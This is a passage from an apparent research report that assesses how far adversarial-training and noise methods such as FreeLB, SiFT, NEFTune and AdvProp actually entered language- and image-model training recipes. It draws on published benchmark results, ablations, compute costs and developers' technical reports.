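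CoLA is one of nine tasks in GLUE, for years the standard benchmark of language understanding. On GLUE's test sets, FreeLB raised BERT-base's average score from 78.3 to 79.4. With seven fine-tuned models combined for each task, RoBERTa-large rose from 88.5 to 88.8. Single-model results show more clearly where the gains arose, so the table gives the median of five FreeLB runs of RoBERTa-large on GLUE's development sets, which researchers can score themselves. For the three largest datasets, the ordinary score is the one RoBERTa's developers published.

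| Task | Training examples | Ordinary fine-tuning | FreeLB | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRPC (paraphrases) | 3,700 | 90.7 | 91.4 | +0.7 |
| STS-B (similarity of sentences) | 7,000 | 92.2 | 92.7 | +0.5 |
| CoLA (grammaticality) | 8,500 | 67.6 | 71.1 | +3.5 |
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 67,000 | 96.6 | 96.8 | +0.2 |
| QNLI (questions and answers) | 108,000 | 94.7 | 95.0 | +0.3 |
| QQP (duplicate questions) | 364,000 | 92.2 | 92.6 | +0.4 |
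| MNLI (inference) | 393,000 | 90.2 | 90.6 | +0.4 |

Scores rose more on the small datasets than on the large ones, although CoLA accounts for much of the difference. This fits what Tsipras and colleagues found with images, where adversarial training raised clean accuracy only when there were few training examples. A large network can memorise a few thousand sentences, and perturbing them makes this harder.

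Some of the reported gains depend on a weak baseline. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice benchmark, FreeLB scored 78.8% on the development set, against 77.6% for Zhu and colleagues' own run of RoBERTa. But RoBERTa's developers had already reported 78.4%, and on the test set FreeLB scored 72.2% and RoBERTa 72.1%.

Zhu and colleagues attributed the improvement to robustness in embedding space. They measured how much the worst small perturbation could raise the loss, and the rise was smallest for FreeLB's models on all three datasets they examined. But robustness did not closely track accuracy in their results. On CoLA, a model trained with ordinary PGD was about 20 times as sensitive to perturbation as one trained with ordinary fine-tuning, yet it scored almost a point higher. On MRPC, FreeLB reduced sensitivity by nearly two thirds, but the score fell by half a point.

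### SMART, ALUM and the move to pretraining

FreeLB teaches a model to give the correct label for a perturbed text. Virtual adversarial training asks for consistency instead, and penalises the model if a small perturbation changes its predictions:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\Big[L\big(f_\theta(x),y\big)+\lambda\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon}D\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,f_\theta(x)\big)\Big].$$

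*x* stands for the embeddings, *f* for the model's predicted probabilities and *D* for the distance between two sets of them. λ sets the weight of consistency relative to ordinary accuracy. Suppose a model gives a positive film review a 90% chance of being positive and the perturbed version 60%. Both classifications are correct, but the second term still pushes the two predictions together. The second term does not use the label *y*, so a wrong label does less damage. TRADES, the method for robust image classifiers, has a similar structure.

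In *SMART*, Jiang, He and colleagues (2019) combined a penalty of this kind with a second one that discourages any single update from changing the model too much. They reported better results for BERT, RoBERTa and a third model on GLUE and three other benchmarks. Because SMART combines two penalties, its overall gain does not measure what the attack alone contributes.

*Adversarial Training for Large Neural Language Models* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) introduced ALUM, which extended the method from fine-tuning to pretraining. Earlier work on adversarial pretraining had covered only LSTMs, an older type of network. Liu and colleagues found that the consistency penalty worked better than training on the label, especially when labels might be noisy. Pretraining labels are noisy because several words often fit the same gap, so the researchers gave the penalty more weight in pretraining,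 with λ set to 10 rather than the 1 used for fine-tuning. They also said adversarial training takes rather a lot of compute.

### VILLA and the price of adversarial pretraining

The clearest evidence of how much the compute-heavy stage adds comes from models that combine images and text. *Large-Scale Adversarial Training for Vision-and-Language Representation Learning* (Gan, Chen and colleagues, 2020) introduced a method called VILLA and applied it mainly to UNITER, then the strongest model of this kind. UNITER takes in a sentence as word embeddings and a photograph as vectors that a separate object detector computes for regions of the image. VILLA perturbs either the word embeddings or the image vectors, never both in the same pass. It trains on the correct answer, as FreeLB does, and adds a consistency penalty.

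The larger UNITER's score on VQA, a set of questions about photographs, rose from 74.0 to 74.9. On VCR, where the model must choose both the right answer and the right reason for it, the score rose from 62.8 to 65.7. Perturbing image vectors alone helped about as much as perturbing word vectors alone. Perturbing features extracted from images therefore avoided the loss of accuracy that usually comes from training on perturbed pixels.

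Gan and colleagues also tested each stage separately on the smaller UNITER. Averaged over six tasks, the scores were:

| Adversarial training in | Average score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Neither stage | 78.06 | |
| Pretraining only | 78.57 | +0.51 |
| Fine-tuning only | 78.88 | +0.82 |
| Both stages | 79.21 | +1.15 |

Adversarial fine-tuning alone produced about 70% of the total gain. Adding adversarial pretraining contributed another 0.33 points but took much more compute. VILLA multiplies the compute for each training step by the number of attack steps, typically three. For the smaller model, Gan and colleagues replaced the second half of 200,000 ordinary pretraining steps with adversarial ones, which by this count doubled the compute. For the larger model, they saved time by making only the last 75,000 of 500,000 steps adversarial, which still added about 30%. They did not give ordinary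 pretraining the same extra compute, so the gain from adversarial pretraining at equal compute could be smaller than 0.33 points or absent.

The VILLA paper concluded that researchers would have to speed up adversarial training to make it more feasible for large-scale pretraining. For the same reason, the team applied VILLA to a second model, LXMERT, only during fine-tuning. LXMERT gained about 0.8 points on average over two tasks. Its accuracy fell on the training data and rose on new data, as one would expect if the perturbations mainly prevent memorisation.

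### DeBERTa

Perturbed embeddings came closest to being used in frontier training with DeBERTa, a Microsoft language model. *DeBERTa* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2020) reported that a version with 1.5 billion parameters scored 89.9 on SuperGLUE, a harder successor to GLUE, against a human baseline of 89.8. The paper described it as the first single model to pass that baseline. Google's T5, with 11 billion parameters, had scored 89.3. All four DeBERTa researchers had also worked on SMART and ALUM.

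The 1.5-billion-parameter model used a variant of virtual adversarial training called scale-invariant fine-tuning, or SiFT. Embedding vectors differ in length between words and between models, so a perturbation of length 1 that drastically changes a vector of length 2 has little effect on one of length 20. According to He and colleagues, this variation grows in models with billions of parameters and makes adversarial training unstable. SiFT therefore normalises the embeddings before perturbing them. Miyato and colleagues had also normalised their embeddings, but for a different reason.

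He and colleagues wrote that the normalisation substantially improved the fine-tuned models and helped the larger ones most. In the main text they gave no figure for this improvement and no SuperGLUE score for the model without SiFT, and they left a fuller study to future work. Their main ablations tested the architecture. On RACE, a reading-comprehension test, removing the new decoder and one part of the new attention mechanism lowered a small DeBERTa's score from 71.7 to 68.1. That experiment did not use SiFT, which He and colleagues applied only to the largest model and only on SuperGLUE.

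SiFT's contribution to the 89.9 is therefore unknown. Even a small contribution may have decided the headline result, because DeBERTa beat the human baseline by only 0.1 points. If SiFT added 0.3 points, as FreeLB did for RoBERTa on GLUE, DeBERTa would have scored 89.6 without it, below the human baseline. A gain of 0.3 points is a minor increase in capability, though, and Pengcheng He and colleagues credited the result mainly to the model's increased size.

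SiFT is applied only during fine-tuning, so it did not affect the pretrained weights that Microsoft released. Microsoft's public code for DeBERTa includes the method, so other developers could apply it. Using it in pretraining would probably have taken too much compute. A smaller DeBERTa took 20 days to pretrain on 96 GPUs, and a three-step attack throughout would have raised that to about 60 days. Pengcheng He and colleagues argued that DeBERTa was easier than T5 to compress and deploy in applications, but they named no Microsoft product that used it. The evidence shows that SiFT was used in a leading benchmark entry, but not that it was used in a production system.

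By then, models had little room to improve on the benchmarks. Several had passed GLUE's human baseline of 87.1 by September 2019. In January 2021, a version of T5 combined with Meena, another Google model, scored 90.2 on SuperGLUE, and a combination of DeBERTa models scored 90.3. Larger models later saturated both leaderboards, so these benchmarks can no longer show whether embedding attacks would help current systems.

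### NEFTune: random noise instead of an attack

Interest then moved to chat models, which developers fine-tune on pairs of instructions and answers. Jain, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *NEFTune*, dropped the attack altogether and added random noise to the embeddings of each training text:

$$x' = x + \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{Ld}}\,\varepsilon,\qquad \varepsilon_{ij}\sim\mathrm{Uniform}(-1,1),$$

where *L* is the number of tokens, *d* the number of values in each embedding and α a noise scale that the developer chooses. For a text of 100 tokens with embeddings of 4,096 values, √(*Ld*) is √409,600, or 640. With α = 5, each value moves by a random amount of at most 5/640, or about 0.008. For a text of 400 tokens the limit halves to 0.004, so the noise vector as a whole keeps roughly the same length of α/√3, here 2.9.

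The noise is mild enough that, in the 5,200 training texts Jain and colleagues checked, no embedding moved closer to another token's embedding than to its own, with α up to 15, the largest value in their experiments. NEFTune needs no gradient to find its perturbation and adds negligible computation. Its scaling rule comes from FreeLB and a related method for graphs. Tom Goldstein of the University of Maryland worked on both FreeLB and NEFTune. Open Philanthropy helped fund NEFTune, as it did AdvXL.

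Jain and colleagues' headline result was for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, fine-tuned on Alpaca, a dataset of instructions with answers from an OpenAI model. They scored it on AlpacaEval, in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of Text-Davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. NEFTune raised the share of comparisons that Llama 2 won from 29.79% to 64.69%. Fine-tuned on three other instruction datasets, the same model already won 62% to 70% of comparisons without NEFTune, which added 7.5 to 9.3 points. NEFTune also raised the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2's share from 75.0% to 88.8% on the one dataset they tried.

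The size of the gain depends strongly on the judge. When ChatGPT replaced GPT-4 as the judge of the Alpaca answers, the score rose from 48.3% to 62.6%, a gain of 14 points instead of 35. In a small blind test on 140 instructions, human annotators also clearly preferred NEFTune, though they were the researchers who had developed it. They chose the NEFTune answer 88 times and the ordinary one 30 times, with 22 draws. That is 74.6% of the decided cases, compared with 92.8% when GPT-4 judged the same two models directly.

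Length is another complication. NEFTune raised the average answer of the Alpaca model from 375 to 1,062 characters, and Jain and colleagues note that both people and models tend to prefer longer answers. They tested this on the first version of Llama, again with GPT-4 as the judge:

| LLaMA-1-7B fine-tuned on Alpaca | Win rate | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 32.4% | 375 |
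| Ordinary, forced to write at least 250 tokens | 38.6% | 1,111 |
| Ordinary, asked for a long and comprehensive answer | 48.0% | 621 |
| NEFTune | 62.0% | 1,058 |

Forcing the ordinary model to keep writing reproduced about a fifth of NEFTune's gain, and asking it for a fuller answer reproduced just over half. Neither control is quite fair, because a model forced to continue after finishing its answer is likely to pad, and the answers written on request were still about 40% shorter than NEFTune's. Length and detail therefore explain a substantial part of the gain, possibly most of it.

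Some evidence suggests that the noise also weakens the model's imitation of its fine-tuning data and lets it draw more on what it learned in pretraining. For Llama 2, raising α from 5 to 15 shortened the answers from 1,062 to 820 characters, but the win rate, with ChatGPT as judge, fell by only 0.7 points. The model trained with NEFTune also fitted the Alpaca data less closely and was slightly better at predicting the answers in a different dataset. Alpaca's own answers average only 270 characters, so a model that copies their style too closely will be terse.

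NEFTune improved the style of answers without a measurable gain in knowledge or reasoning. Scores on four standard multiple-choice benchmarks, including the broad knowledge test MMLU, stayed about the same with and without noise. Jain and colleagues presented this as reassurance that NEFTune does no harm. It also means that the 35-point gain on AlpacaEval did not spill over into a comparable rise in general capability.

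NEFTune's results also cast doubt on whether FreeLB's gains come from its attack. Jain and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-1 with both methods on one instruction dataset and used ChatGPT as the judge. The win rate was 62.3% with ordinary training, 63.5% with a tuned version of FreeLB and 67.5% with NEFTune. In this single comparison, NEFTune's random noise worked better than the attack for preventing overfitting and took much less computation. Developers still need embedding attacks for other purposes, such as strengthening a chat model's refusals.

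### Noise in the recipes of Yi and TeleChat

At least one prominent family of open chat models used NEFTune. *Yi* (01.AI, 2024) reports a noise scale of 45 for Yi-34B-Chat and 5 for Yi-6B-Chat. The larger model scored about as well as GPT-3.5 on most benchmarks, so it was a strong open model for its time but not at the frontier.

A scale of 45 is three times the highest that Jain and colleagues tried, but the formula adds less noise to longer texts. If the training texts filled Yi's limit of 4,096 tokens, the noise changed each value in the larger model's embeddings by at most 0.008. Shorter dialogues would have received more noise. In the experiments of Jain and colleagues, the maximum change works out to between 0.003 and 0.010 for texts that filled their limit of 512 tokens.

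01.AI fine-tuned on fewer than 10,000 dialogues for 300 steps of 64 examples, so the models probably trained on each dialogue about twice or more. A large model can easily overfit so little data. The company adopted NEFTune but did not report a comparison with and without the noise, so it is unclear whether the technique improved the result. It attributed Yi's performance mainly to the quality of the data.

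In *TeleChat Technical Report*, He, Wang and colleagues (2024) at China Telecom fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model with and without NEFTune and asked people to choose between the answers. The NEFTune model won 55% of comparisons when training data was limited, but 48% with the full set of 4,000,000 samples. They concluded that the benefit becomes negligible when there is plenty of data, and suggest this is because a model is less likely to overfit a large dataset.

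The two percentages are less precise than they look, because the report gives neither the number of comparisons nor the size of the smaller dataset. In 200 comparisons between two equally good models, a given model would win at least 55% by chance about one time in eleven. The 48% is best read as a tie. Still, the direction of the results matches FreeLB's larger gains on small datasets, and the results come from a developer with no stake in the method. If noise helps mainly by preventing overfitting, it should matter even less in pretraining, where a model sees most of its text only once.

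### Noise in the training text itself

Recent work has examined noise that developers do not add on purpose. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) reports experiments on sentiment classification, question answering and translation with three models, the largest of them Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. Researchers damaged 20%, 30% or 40% of the training examples, giving some wrong answers and adding typing or grammatical errors to the input of others.

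Wrong answers did the most harm. Reversing 40% of the labels cut the half-billion-parameter Qwen2's accuracy on sentiment classification from 94.4% to 57.7%, while typing errors at the same rate left it at 94.2%. Errors in the input appeared to help in some cases. Qwen2's question-answering score rose from 68.0 to between 69.6 and 70.7 with either kind of input error, which resembles a weak version of NEFTune's effect.

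These small gains may be due to chance. Llama 2 scored a point higher on sentiment with 30% of the labels reversed than with clean labels, which is hard to explain except by variation between training runs. In question answering, it scored 52.2 with 30% of the answers wrong and 73.9 with 40% wrong. When scores vary that much, a difference of one or two points is weak evidence of a real gain.

Training with noise works more reliably when the aim is robustness. Tao and colleagues at Amazon trained models on deliberately corrupted text, which improved accuracy on noisy inputs by up to 19% and left performance on clean text about the same.

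## What published image-model recipes contain

Developers of image classifiers often published their full training settings, including individual parameter values. These recipes are good evidence of which robustness methods the developers used, but they seldom show why developers left a method out or, without an ablation, how much the methods they used helped.

### Classifiers trained on ImageNet

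Between 2019 and 2022, the leading classifiers trained on ImageNet shared a small stock of augmentations and regularisers, or steps against overfitting. RandAugment, a simpler alternative to AutoAugment, applies a few operations such as rotation or a change of contrast, chosen at random with equal probability. Mixup blends two images and their labels. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) gives the rule as

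$$\tilde{x}=\lambda x_1+(1-\lambda)x_2,\qquad \tilde{y}=\lambda y_1+(1-\lambda)y_2,$$

where λ lies between 0 and 1. CutMix pastes a region of one image into another. In an example from the survey *Avoiding Overfitting* (2022), an aeroplane covers 30% of a picture of a cat, and the label becomes 70% cat and 30% aeroplane. Cutout and random erasing cover up part of an image. Label smoothing lowers the target for the correct class slightly below 100% and spreads the remainder over the other classes. Stochastic depth skips randomly chosen layers during training.

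The table below starts with Google's original *EfficientNet* family (2019) and its AdvProp version. Two more recipes come from teams that overlapped with AdvProp's. *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification* (Xie, Luong and colleagues, 2019) added unlabelled images, and *EfficientNetV2* (Tan and Le, 2021) redesigned the family for faster training. DeiT, from *Training data-efficient image transformers & distillation through attention* (2020), is a vision transformer trained on ImageNet alone. ResNet-RS, from *Revisiting ResNets* (2021), combines the older ResNet design with newer training methods. ConvNeXt, from *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022), is a modernised convolutional network, the type that includes ResNets and EfficientNets.

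| Model | Date | Augmentations and regularisers | Adversarial step | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet | May 2019 | AutoAugment, dropout, stochastic depth | None listed | *EfficientNet* |
| EfficientNet with AdvProp | Nov 2019 | AutoAugment | PGD, 1 to 5 steps | Cihang Xie and colleagues |
| Noisy Student | Nov 2019 | RandAugment, dropout, stochastic depth | None listed | Qizhe Xie and colleagues |
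| DeiT | Dec 2020 | RandAugment, mixup, CutMix, random erasing, label smoothing, stochastic depth, repeated augmentation | None listed | *Training data-efficient image transformers & distillation through attention* |
| ResNet-RS | Mar 2021 | RandAugment, label smoothing, dropout, stochastic depth | None listed | *Revisiting ResNets* |
| EfficientNetV2 | Apr 2021 | RandAugment, mixup, dropout, stochastic depth, weight averaging | None listed | Tan and Le |
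| ConvNeXt | Jan 2022 | RandAugment, mixup, CutMix, random erasing, label smoothing, stochastic depth, weight averaging | None listed | *A ConvNet for the 2020s* |

ConvNeXt uses the same settings as DeiT for RandAugment, mixup, CutMix, random erasing and label smoothing, although ConvNeXt is a convolutional network and DeiT is a transformer. Its developers probably adopted all of these settings together without retesting each one.

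### AdvProp after publication

Google released EfficientNet checkpoints trained with AdvProp, including the record-setting B8. Mingxing Tan and Quoc Le, who had both worked on AdvProp, left it out of the next generation of EfficientNet. AdvProp's grade is therefore "adopted, then dropped".

Tan and Le did not explain the omission, and their main results table contains no AdvProp network. Training time is a likely reason, since they wanted faster training. On 32 Google TPU cores, ordinary B7 took 139 hours to reach 84.7%. At 3 to 7 times the compute, AdvProp would have needed roughly 420 to 970 hours to bring B7 to between 85.0% and 85.2%. EfficientNetV2-L reached 85.7% in 24 hours.

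Part of the saving came from progressive learning, which starts with small images and weak augmentation and increases both during training. When Tan and Le applied it to the original B7, accuracy rose from 84.7% to 85.0% and training time fell to 54 hours. One-step AdvProp had also brought B7 to 85.0%, from a slightly lower baseline, at three times the compute.

Adding data was also a more efficient way to raise accuracy. Tan and Le pretrained EfficientNetV2-L on ImageNet-21k, a public collection of about 13 million photographs. Accuracy rose by 1.1 points, to 86.8%, while training time rose only from 24 to 26 hours because the network made far fewer passes over the larger collection.

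AdvProp may have added little to training that already used RandAugment. In a test by Tan and Le, a network trained on 128-pixel images did best with the weakest of three RandAugment settings, while at 300 pixels the strongest setting was best, beating the weakest by 0.7 points. They argue that a network working on larger images has more capacity and overfits more easily. Similarly, AdvProp worked best with weak attacks on small networks and strong attacks on large ones. If both methods mainly prevent overfitting, a developer has good reason to prefer RandAugment, which needs no extra passes through the network.

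Changes in architecture may also have discouraged the use of AdvProp, whose original form needs a second set of batch normalisation layers. Some newer networks don't use batch normalisation. One of them, NFNet-F4, scores 85.9% in Tan and Le's comparison, slightly above EfficientNetV2-L. The adapters that Rebuffi and colleagues tested in 2022 removed the need for the second set of layers, but ConvNeXt and most of the other recipes in the table had appeared by then.

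Mei and colleagues list later academic extensions of AdvProp to object detection, learning without labels and training with very large batches. They also write that the large amount of computation AdvProp needs for training limited its use on larger networks and datasets. *Universal Pyramid Adversarial Training for Improved ViT Performance* (2023) describes a way to reduce this computation for vision transformers. The method maintains one perturbation for all images and updates it with gradients that training computes anyway. Training took 26.6 hours, compared with 36.5 for an earlier method that attacks each image separately.

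The new method raised accuracy by up to 1.97 points over the 72.9% reached by ordinary training. With a different augmentation recipe, which already brought ordinary training to 79.8%, the gain was at most 0.44 points. This resembles the overlap between AdvProp and AutoAugment and suggests that adversarial training would add little to the heavily augmented recipes leading developers were using.

### Noisy Student and unlabelled images

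Noisy Student appeared in the same month as AdvProp, also from Google, and raised accuracy much further. Its training goes as follows:

1. Train a teacher network on ImageNet's labelled images.
2. Have the teacher predict labels for a large set of unlabelled images, without any noise.
3. Train a student network of the same size or larger on both sets, using RandAugment, dropout and stochastic depth as noise.
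4. Make the student the new teacher and repeat.

The unlabelled images came from JFT, an internal Google collection of about 300 million. Qizhe Xie and colleagues removed images that the labelling network was unsure about and limited the number per class, which left 81 million different images. The table compares Noisy Student's gains in ImageNet accuracy with AdvProp's. On B0 to B7, Noisy Student used only one round, with a student the same size as its teacher.

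| | AdvProp | Noisy Student |
|---|---|---|
| Gain on B0 to B4 | 0.2 to 0.4 points | about 0.8 points |
| Gain on B7 | 0.7 points | about 0.8 points |
| Gain on the largest network tried | 0.7 points (B8) | 2.9 points (L2) |
| Extra images | None | 81 million, unlabelled |
| Training passes per labelled image on B7 | 7 | 4, plus training the teacher |

On B7, the two methods gave roughly the same gain for a similar amount of compute, and AdvProp needed no extra data. The difference between their best results arose when Google enlarged the network. EfficientNet-L2, with 480 million parameters, scored 85.5% with ordinary training, only half a point above B7. Three rounds of Noisy Student raised this to 88.4%. Nobody reported AdvProp on a network of that size, so the two methods can't be compared directly at that scale.

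The result also took far more compute than the B7 experiments. A single round of training L2, with 14 unlabelled images for each labelled one, took six days on 2,048 TPU cores, about 66 times the core-hours that Tan and Le measured for ordinary B7. The last round used 28 unlabelled images for each labelled one.

Much of the gain came from noise. In an ablation on B5, accuracy was 84.0% with ordinary training and 85.1% with Noisy Student, but only 84.3% when Qizhe Xie and colleagues removed all noise from the unlabelled images. They argue that a student given the same unaltered images as its teacher can do little more than copy it. With noise, the student has to match the teacher's prediction on an altered version of the image. The consistency terms in AugMix and virtual adversarial training serve a similar purpose.

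Noisy Student was designed to improve accuracy, so it does not count as spillover from robustness research. Qizhe Xie and colleagues called its large gains on damaged images surprising because they had not optimised for robustness. They also noted that RandAugment's changes to brightness, contrast and sharpness overlap slightly with the corruptions in the ImageNet-C test.

### Where the common augmentations came from

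The number of robustness methods in these recipes depends on how one classifies the shared augmentations. RandAugment and Cutout were devised for purposes other than robustness. The RandAugment paper's subtitle describes practical automated augmentation with a reduced search space, and the Cutout paper's title refers to improved regularisation. Label smoothing and random erasing probably also belong in this group. *Revisiting ResNets* lists label smoothing as a regulariser, along with dropout and weight decay, and DeiT's developers used random erasing to get more out of limited data.

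Random erasing was gradually replacing Cutout. *ResNet strikes back* (2021) documents timm, the code library that DeiT's developers built on. timm's version of RandAugment omits Cutout by default and uses a separate random-erasing step instead, which changes the mean and standard deviation of the images less. Tan and Le used Cutout only when they fine-tuned EfficientNetV2 on small datasets.

Mixup and CutMix are harder to classify. *Avoiding Overfitting* presents both as regularisers but also credits mixup with helping a network learn from corrupted inputs. If the inventors of the two methods wanted robustness as well as accuracy, part of the gain from both counts as spillover from robustness research.

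The choice matters because DeiT depended heavily on them. Its developers removed or replaced one step at a time and measured accuracy on ImageNet:

| DeiT-B recipe | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Complete | 81.8% |
| AutoAugment in place of RandAugment | 81.2% |
| Without CutMix | 80.0% |
| Without RandAugment | 79.6% |
| Without mixup | 78.7% |
| Without repeated augmentation | 76.5% |
| Without mixup and CutMix | 75.8% |

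DeiT lost 6.0 points of accuracy without mixup and CutMix, more than eight times what AdvProp added to B7. This comparison exaggerates the importance of mixup and CutMix, because no other settings changed when they were removed, and retuning would probably have recovered some of the loss. Training failed almost completely in two other trials, one without random erasing and one without stochastic depth, possibly also because the other settings weren't retuned.

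Another reason for the large effects is that DeiT had little data for a vision transformer. Vision transformers have fewer built-in assumptions about images than convolutional networks, so they need more examples, and *Training data-efficient image transformers & distillation through attention* gives this as the reason for the strong augmentation. The original ViT-B had the same architecture and also trained on ImageNet for 300 epochs, but it used dropout and none of DeiT's augmentations. It reached 77.9% on 384-pixel images, against 83.1% for DeiT.

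Later developers kept changing the package to improve accuracy. *DeiT III* (2022) replaced the learned augmentation policies with a simpler set of hand-picked operations inspired by self-supervised learning, in which networks learn without labels. The new set worked best of those compared on vision transformers, but on a ResNet-50, RandAugment did about as well and AutoAugment did better.

The table lists no augmentations developed specifically for robustness. Timm offers AugMix alongside RandAugment, so developers who used the library could have added it easily, but none of the seven recipes lists it. The recipes also omit DeepAugment and PixMix, two later augmentations from robustness research, and stylised images, which keep the original image's overall shapes but remove its fine texture. Barring unreported trials, the evidence supports grading these methods "academic only".

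One possible explanation is that larger networks already brought bigger robustness gains. In a comparison by Qizhe Xie and colleagues, a network trained on stylised images had a mean corruption error of 69.3 on ImageNet-C, against 76.7 for an ordinary ResNet-50. EfficientNet-L2 scored 42.5 with ordinary training and 28.3 with Noisy Student.

### Fewer augmentations for web-scale data

Developers dropped most of this package when they moved from ImageNet's 1.28 million photographs to hundreds of millions of images from the web. The clearest example is CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million images and their captions. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) states that a random square crop was the only augmentation. The recipe still included weight decay, which keeps a network's weights small, but it had no RandAugment, mixup, CutMix or random erasing.

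OpenAI's researchers wrote that they could simplify CLIP's training procedure because the dataset was so large that "over-fitting is not a major concern". CLIP's training made 32 passes over its images, compared with 300 for DeiT. With fewer passes, a network has less opportunity to memorise each image, so there is less memorisation for augmentation to prevent.

Experiments with smaller datasets support this explanation. *SLIP* (2021) reports that a few simple changes, mainly to augmentation, significantly improved a re-implementation of CLIP trained on 15 million images. In *Scaling (Down) CLIP* (2024), all three augmentation methods tested, including RandAugment, improved on plain CLIP. But when training lasted a single epoch, augmentation lowered zero-shot accuracy (accuracy on classes the model knows only by name). TeleChat's developers similarly found that adding noise to word embeddings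 stopped helping once they had plenty of data.

Training recipes can also differ by dataset within a single paper. *Invisible Shortcuts* (2026) reports training vision transformers on ImageNet for 300 epochs with RandAugment and mixup. For its models trained on Re-LAION-2B, a web collection of captioned images, it lists 32 epochs and weight decay but neither augmentation.

In ConvNeXt, an intermediate case, the developers trained versions on ImageNet and on ImageNet-22K, which is roughly ten times larger. For the larger dataset, they kept the same augmentations but cut the base-size network's stochastic depth rate from 0.5 to 0.1. Strong augmentation can return when developers fine-tune a web-trained model on a small dataset. SLIP used it, along with strong regularisation, when fine-tuning on ImageNet.

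Captions also make some augmentations harder to use. Mixup blends labels by percentage, which does not work with sentences. Changing an image's colours can make its caption wrong, and cropping can remove the object the caption describes. OpenAI's researchers did not mention these problems, so the problems may not have influenced the decision.

CLIP's largest vision transformer took 12 days to train on 256 GPUs. Adding AdvProp's adversarial step, which multiplies training compute by 3 to 7, would have extended the same run to about 36 to 84 days. AdvProp improves clean accuracy mainly by reducing overfitting, which OpenAI's researchers thought was hardly a problem for CLIP.

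### Image encoders in the multimodal models of 2026

Open multimodal models usually combine a language model with a pretrained image encoder. The recipes below come from *Intern-S1-Pro* (2026), which describes a scientific model with about a trillion parameters, and from two papers about encoders for multimodal models, *FineViT* (2026) and *TuringViT* (2026). CLIP, which uses contrastive training to match images with captions, is included for comparison.

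| Encoder | Date | Main training steps | Augmentation or masking | Adversarial step | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Mar 2021 | Contrastive, 400 million pairs | Random square crop | None listed | *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* |
| Intern-S1-Pro | Mar 2026 | Contrastive, about 300 million pairs | Not stated with the objective | None described | *Intern-S1-Pro* |
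| FineViT | Mar 2026 | Masked images, then contrastive, then questions and answers with a language model | 75% of each image masked in the first stage | None among the main stages | *FineViT* |
| TuringViT | June 2026 | Masked images, then contrastive, then video | 40% of patches masked in the first stage | None among the main stages | *TuringViT* |

Masking has a different purpose from random erasing, although it looks like a stronger form of it. Random erasing leaves the label unchanged and trains a network to recognise an object with part of it missing. In TuringViT's first stage, the encoder has to reconstruct the features that an existing CLIP model computes at each hidden patch. FineViT's encoder learns in a similar way from DINOv3, a model trained without labels. Predicting the features of hidden patches is thus the training task itself, and the method comes from self-supervised learning.

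The table lists the objectives but not the smaller changes developers made to the images, so whether the three encoders from 2026 also used steps such as RandAugment is best graded "unknown". The evidence that they were not trained adversarially is somewhat stronger, because adversarial training multiplies the compute and developers would normally mention such a step among the main stages.

Many developers reuse an existing encoder rather than train their own. The models in *20/20 Vision Language Models* (2026) combine Qwen3 language models with the encoder of SigLIP 2, a 2025 successor to CLIP. Experiments in *Beyond Language Modeling* (2026) use SigLIP 2 and DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3. Because so many projects share a few encoders, an encoder team's decision about whether to include a robustness step affects every project that uses its encoder. An adversarially trained encoder such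 as ΔCLIP could have replaced SigLIP 2 in the 20/20 models, but it would probably have lowered their scores on ordinary images slightly, as it did in LLaVA.

Some recent models have no image encoder. *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?* (2026) studies a design in which a single linear layer turns each 32-by-32-pixel patch into an input for the language model, which learns from text and images together. Any augmentation or attack on the images would then have to be part of the main training run, where extra passes take the most compute. Strong augmentation would also be a poor fit for much of the data. Images used to teach the model to read text account for 28% of the image-text tokens, and a random crop of a scanned page can remove the words it has to read.

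## What published language-model recipes contain

Microsoft used 8,192 Nvidia GB200 chips to pretrain MAI-Thinking-1, a reasoning model with about a trillion parameters, on 30 trillion tokens of text. Adversarial training usually at least doubles the computation per token, so a developer would need good evidence of a benefit before using it at this scale.

Developers' technical reports are the best public evidence of what they did. The table below compares *MAI-Thinking-1* (Microsoft AI, 2026), *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) and, as an older example, *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025). "Not mentioned" means the developers describe the stages in the second column without mentioning the method.

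| Report | Stages compared | Adversarial perturbation of inputs or embeddings | Random noise on inputs or embeddings | Dropout | Label smoothing | Deliberately corrupted text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *MAI-Thinking-1* | Pretraining | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | 0.15 at each layer's output | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| *DeepSeek-V4* | Pretraining and post-training | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Token-splitting and fill-in-middle, purpose not stated |
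| *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* | Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

No entry in the table is marked "reported as absent", a label that applies only when developers write that they left a method out. Microsoft writes that it used no text generated by language models in pretraining, but synthetic data is not one of the methods in the table.

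As with the image encoders of 2026, a method's absence from a report is stronger evidence that it wasn't used if the method takes a lot of compute. DeepSeek's team describes a remedy for sudden jumps in the training loss that slows training by about 20% while it is active, and gives the exact range, from −10 to 10, to which they limit certain values inside the network. A team that reports such details would probably also have mentioned an adversarial step in pretraining. A team could easily leave out dropout and label smoothing, which need almost no extra compute and take one number each to specify. DeepSeek's team also refers readers to DeepSeek-V3, the previous generation, for architectural details that they do not repeat.

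The two entries under corrupted text are borderline. Fill-in-middle reorders a document without damaging its text, so that the model learns to write a missing passage from the text on both sides. DeepSeek's team also adopted token-splitting from DeepSeek-V3, which they mention without explaining. Otherwise, all three developers describe removing poor text rather than adding errors. Microsoft deleted spam and repeated navigation bars, DeepSeek filtered out pages generated from templates, and the Qwen team used earlier Qwen models to reject low-quality samples.

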